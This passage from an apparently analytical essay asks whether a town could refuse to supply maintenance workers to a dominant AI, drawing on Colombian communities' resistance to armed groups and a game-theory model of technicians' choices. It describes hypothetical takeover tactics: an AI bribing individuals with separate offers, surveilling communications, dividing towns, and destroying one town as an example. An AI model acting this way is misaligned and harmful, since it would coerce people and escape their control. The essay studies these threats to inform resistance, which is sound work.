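A company whose chatbot seems biased may lose customers, which gives it a reason for restraint. A dominant AI would not have that reason if people had no other system to turn to. Nobody has measured how years of covert persuasion about many topics would affect people.

The AI might not need to persuade anyone if it could pay them. It could offer to cancel one technician's debts and find medical treatment for another's mother, and it would need only the 40 people easiest to win over. In Puerto Gaitán, the paramilitary commander made his offers to an indigenous community, whose leaders could refuse on everyone's behalf. An AI could instead make 120 separate offers on the same evening.

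The town could require technicians to report every offer to a meeting. Some would keep theirs secret, but their neighbours would soon see them going to work at the data centre. The town could then exclude them from the common fund or stop dealing with them, as long as most residents supported the rule.

### Allies and rivals

No human institution could overrule a dominant AI, so most of the allies that Colombian villages turned to could do little for a town that refused it. Foreign observers might still report the AI's actions, but this would protect people only if the AI cared what anyone thought of it or still needed the cooperation of the report's readers.

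Rival AIs would help more. Thompson argues that if several powerful AIs competed for what people produce, each would have to limit what it took, because people could move to another. But AIs that act together against people count as one dominant AI, so people would have nowhere to go. Even with real rivals, 5,000 people could not easily leave their homes, and a rival might accept only the technicians.

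Thompson also considers people trapped under a single AI. A patient AI should take only part of their output, since ruining them would leave it less to take later. He thinks the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI cares little about the future.

By this argument, people in general are safer than any one town. If an AI drew equally on 10,000 towns, it would lose only 0.01 percent of its income by destroying one, and might frighten the others into obeying. The Islamic State made an example of the Sheitat tribe in this way.

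The maintenance workers might have another source of influence if the AI consisted of many separate systems. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) argues that people could encourage AI systems to treat them well by choosing which ones to restore after failures. Workers at the data centre might do this by repairing the better-behaved systems first. They would have to know which those were, and their influence would shrink as the systems learned to restore themselves. A town that sent no workers would give up this influence, since only those who had accepted the job could use it.

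That leaves other communities as the most likely allies. If the surrounding towns also refused, the AI could not easily replace the 40 workers. But the towns would have to agree to this while the AI could watch their communications and make each town a separate offer.

### Would a common threat unite people?

People might find it easier to unite against an AI than against an armed group. In a civil war, villagers have relatives on one side, or land they hope to gain if that side wins. Hardly anyone would gain from an AI's final victory, so almost everyone would have a reason to prevent it. People can also quickly go from obeying to revolting once they believe enough others will join them.

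A refusal could build on unease about AI, which is already widespread. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 63 percent of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 71 percent expected it to make their personal information less secure. But telling a pollster this requires no sacrifice, and many of the same people may use AI every day.

Few people would probably want the AI to win, but it could get their help without offering them a share in its victory. It would only have to make cooperation worthwhile for each of them now. Kulveit and colleagues describe how companies already have a financial reason to resist regulation of AI, while states compete to develop it and individuals benefit personally from embracing it. All of them can act on these incentives without wanting people to lose power.

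Suppose one technician values a successful refusal at 100 and the AI's reward at 20. His choice decides the outcome only if exactly 39 of the other technicians accept. If he thinks the chance of that is 5 percent, refusing brings him 5 on average and means giving up the reward of 20. He accepts, and so does everyone else who reasons the same way, although all of them would rather the town refused.

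A greater danger makes unity easier. If he valued a successful refusal at 500, refusing would be worth 25 to him on average, which is more than the reward. But the AI could then raise the reward to 30. In a group of thousands, his chance of deciding the outcome would usually be much smaller, so even a terrible threat might not be enough to make him refuse.

People do not always reason like this. Many in San José accepted great danger for the sake of their neighbours, and a technician might refuse because he thought the work was wrong. The Carare association and the Peace Community also gave people reasons to keep their promises, such as their neighbours' respect and the risk of losing the group's protection. A common threat can make people want rules that hold them to their promises, but somebody still has to create and enforce those rules.

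The technicians might also doubt that the reward would last. Mohseni draws on earlier research into conflict, which found that a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. A technician who expects a robot to replace him in two years has less to gain by accepting, though he might also take the wages while he still can.

Suppose the town has grain for two weeks, its panel is out of practice, and the AI can observe about half of what people do. On the earlier figures, 64 technicians would openly defy the AI, 17 too few for the refusal to hold. With the neighbouring towns still undecided, an outright refusal would probably fail.

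The town might do better by negotiating while the AI still needs its workers. It could offer crews that the panel chooses and replaces each month, with no private contracts, in exchange for grain and parts for an independent water pump, delivered in advance. Each delivery would make the town better able to manage without a deal the next time they negotiate. Under the definitions used here, this would be cooperation rather than refusal, though the town would keep some of its autonomy, as the settlement in the Nudo de Paramillo did under the FARC. The AI might agree if it needed the repairs soon and did not mind who chose the crews, but not if the next town would send 40 workers without conditions.
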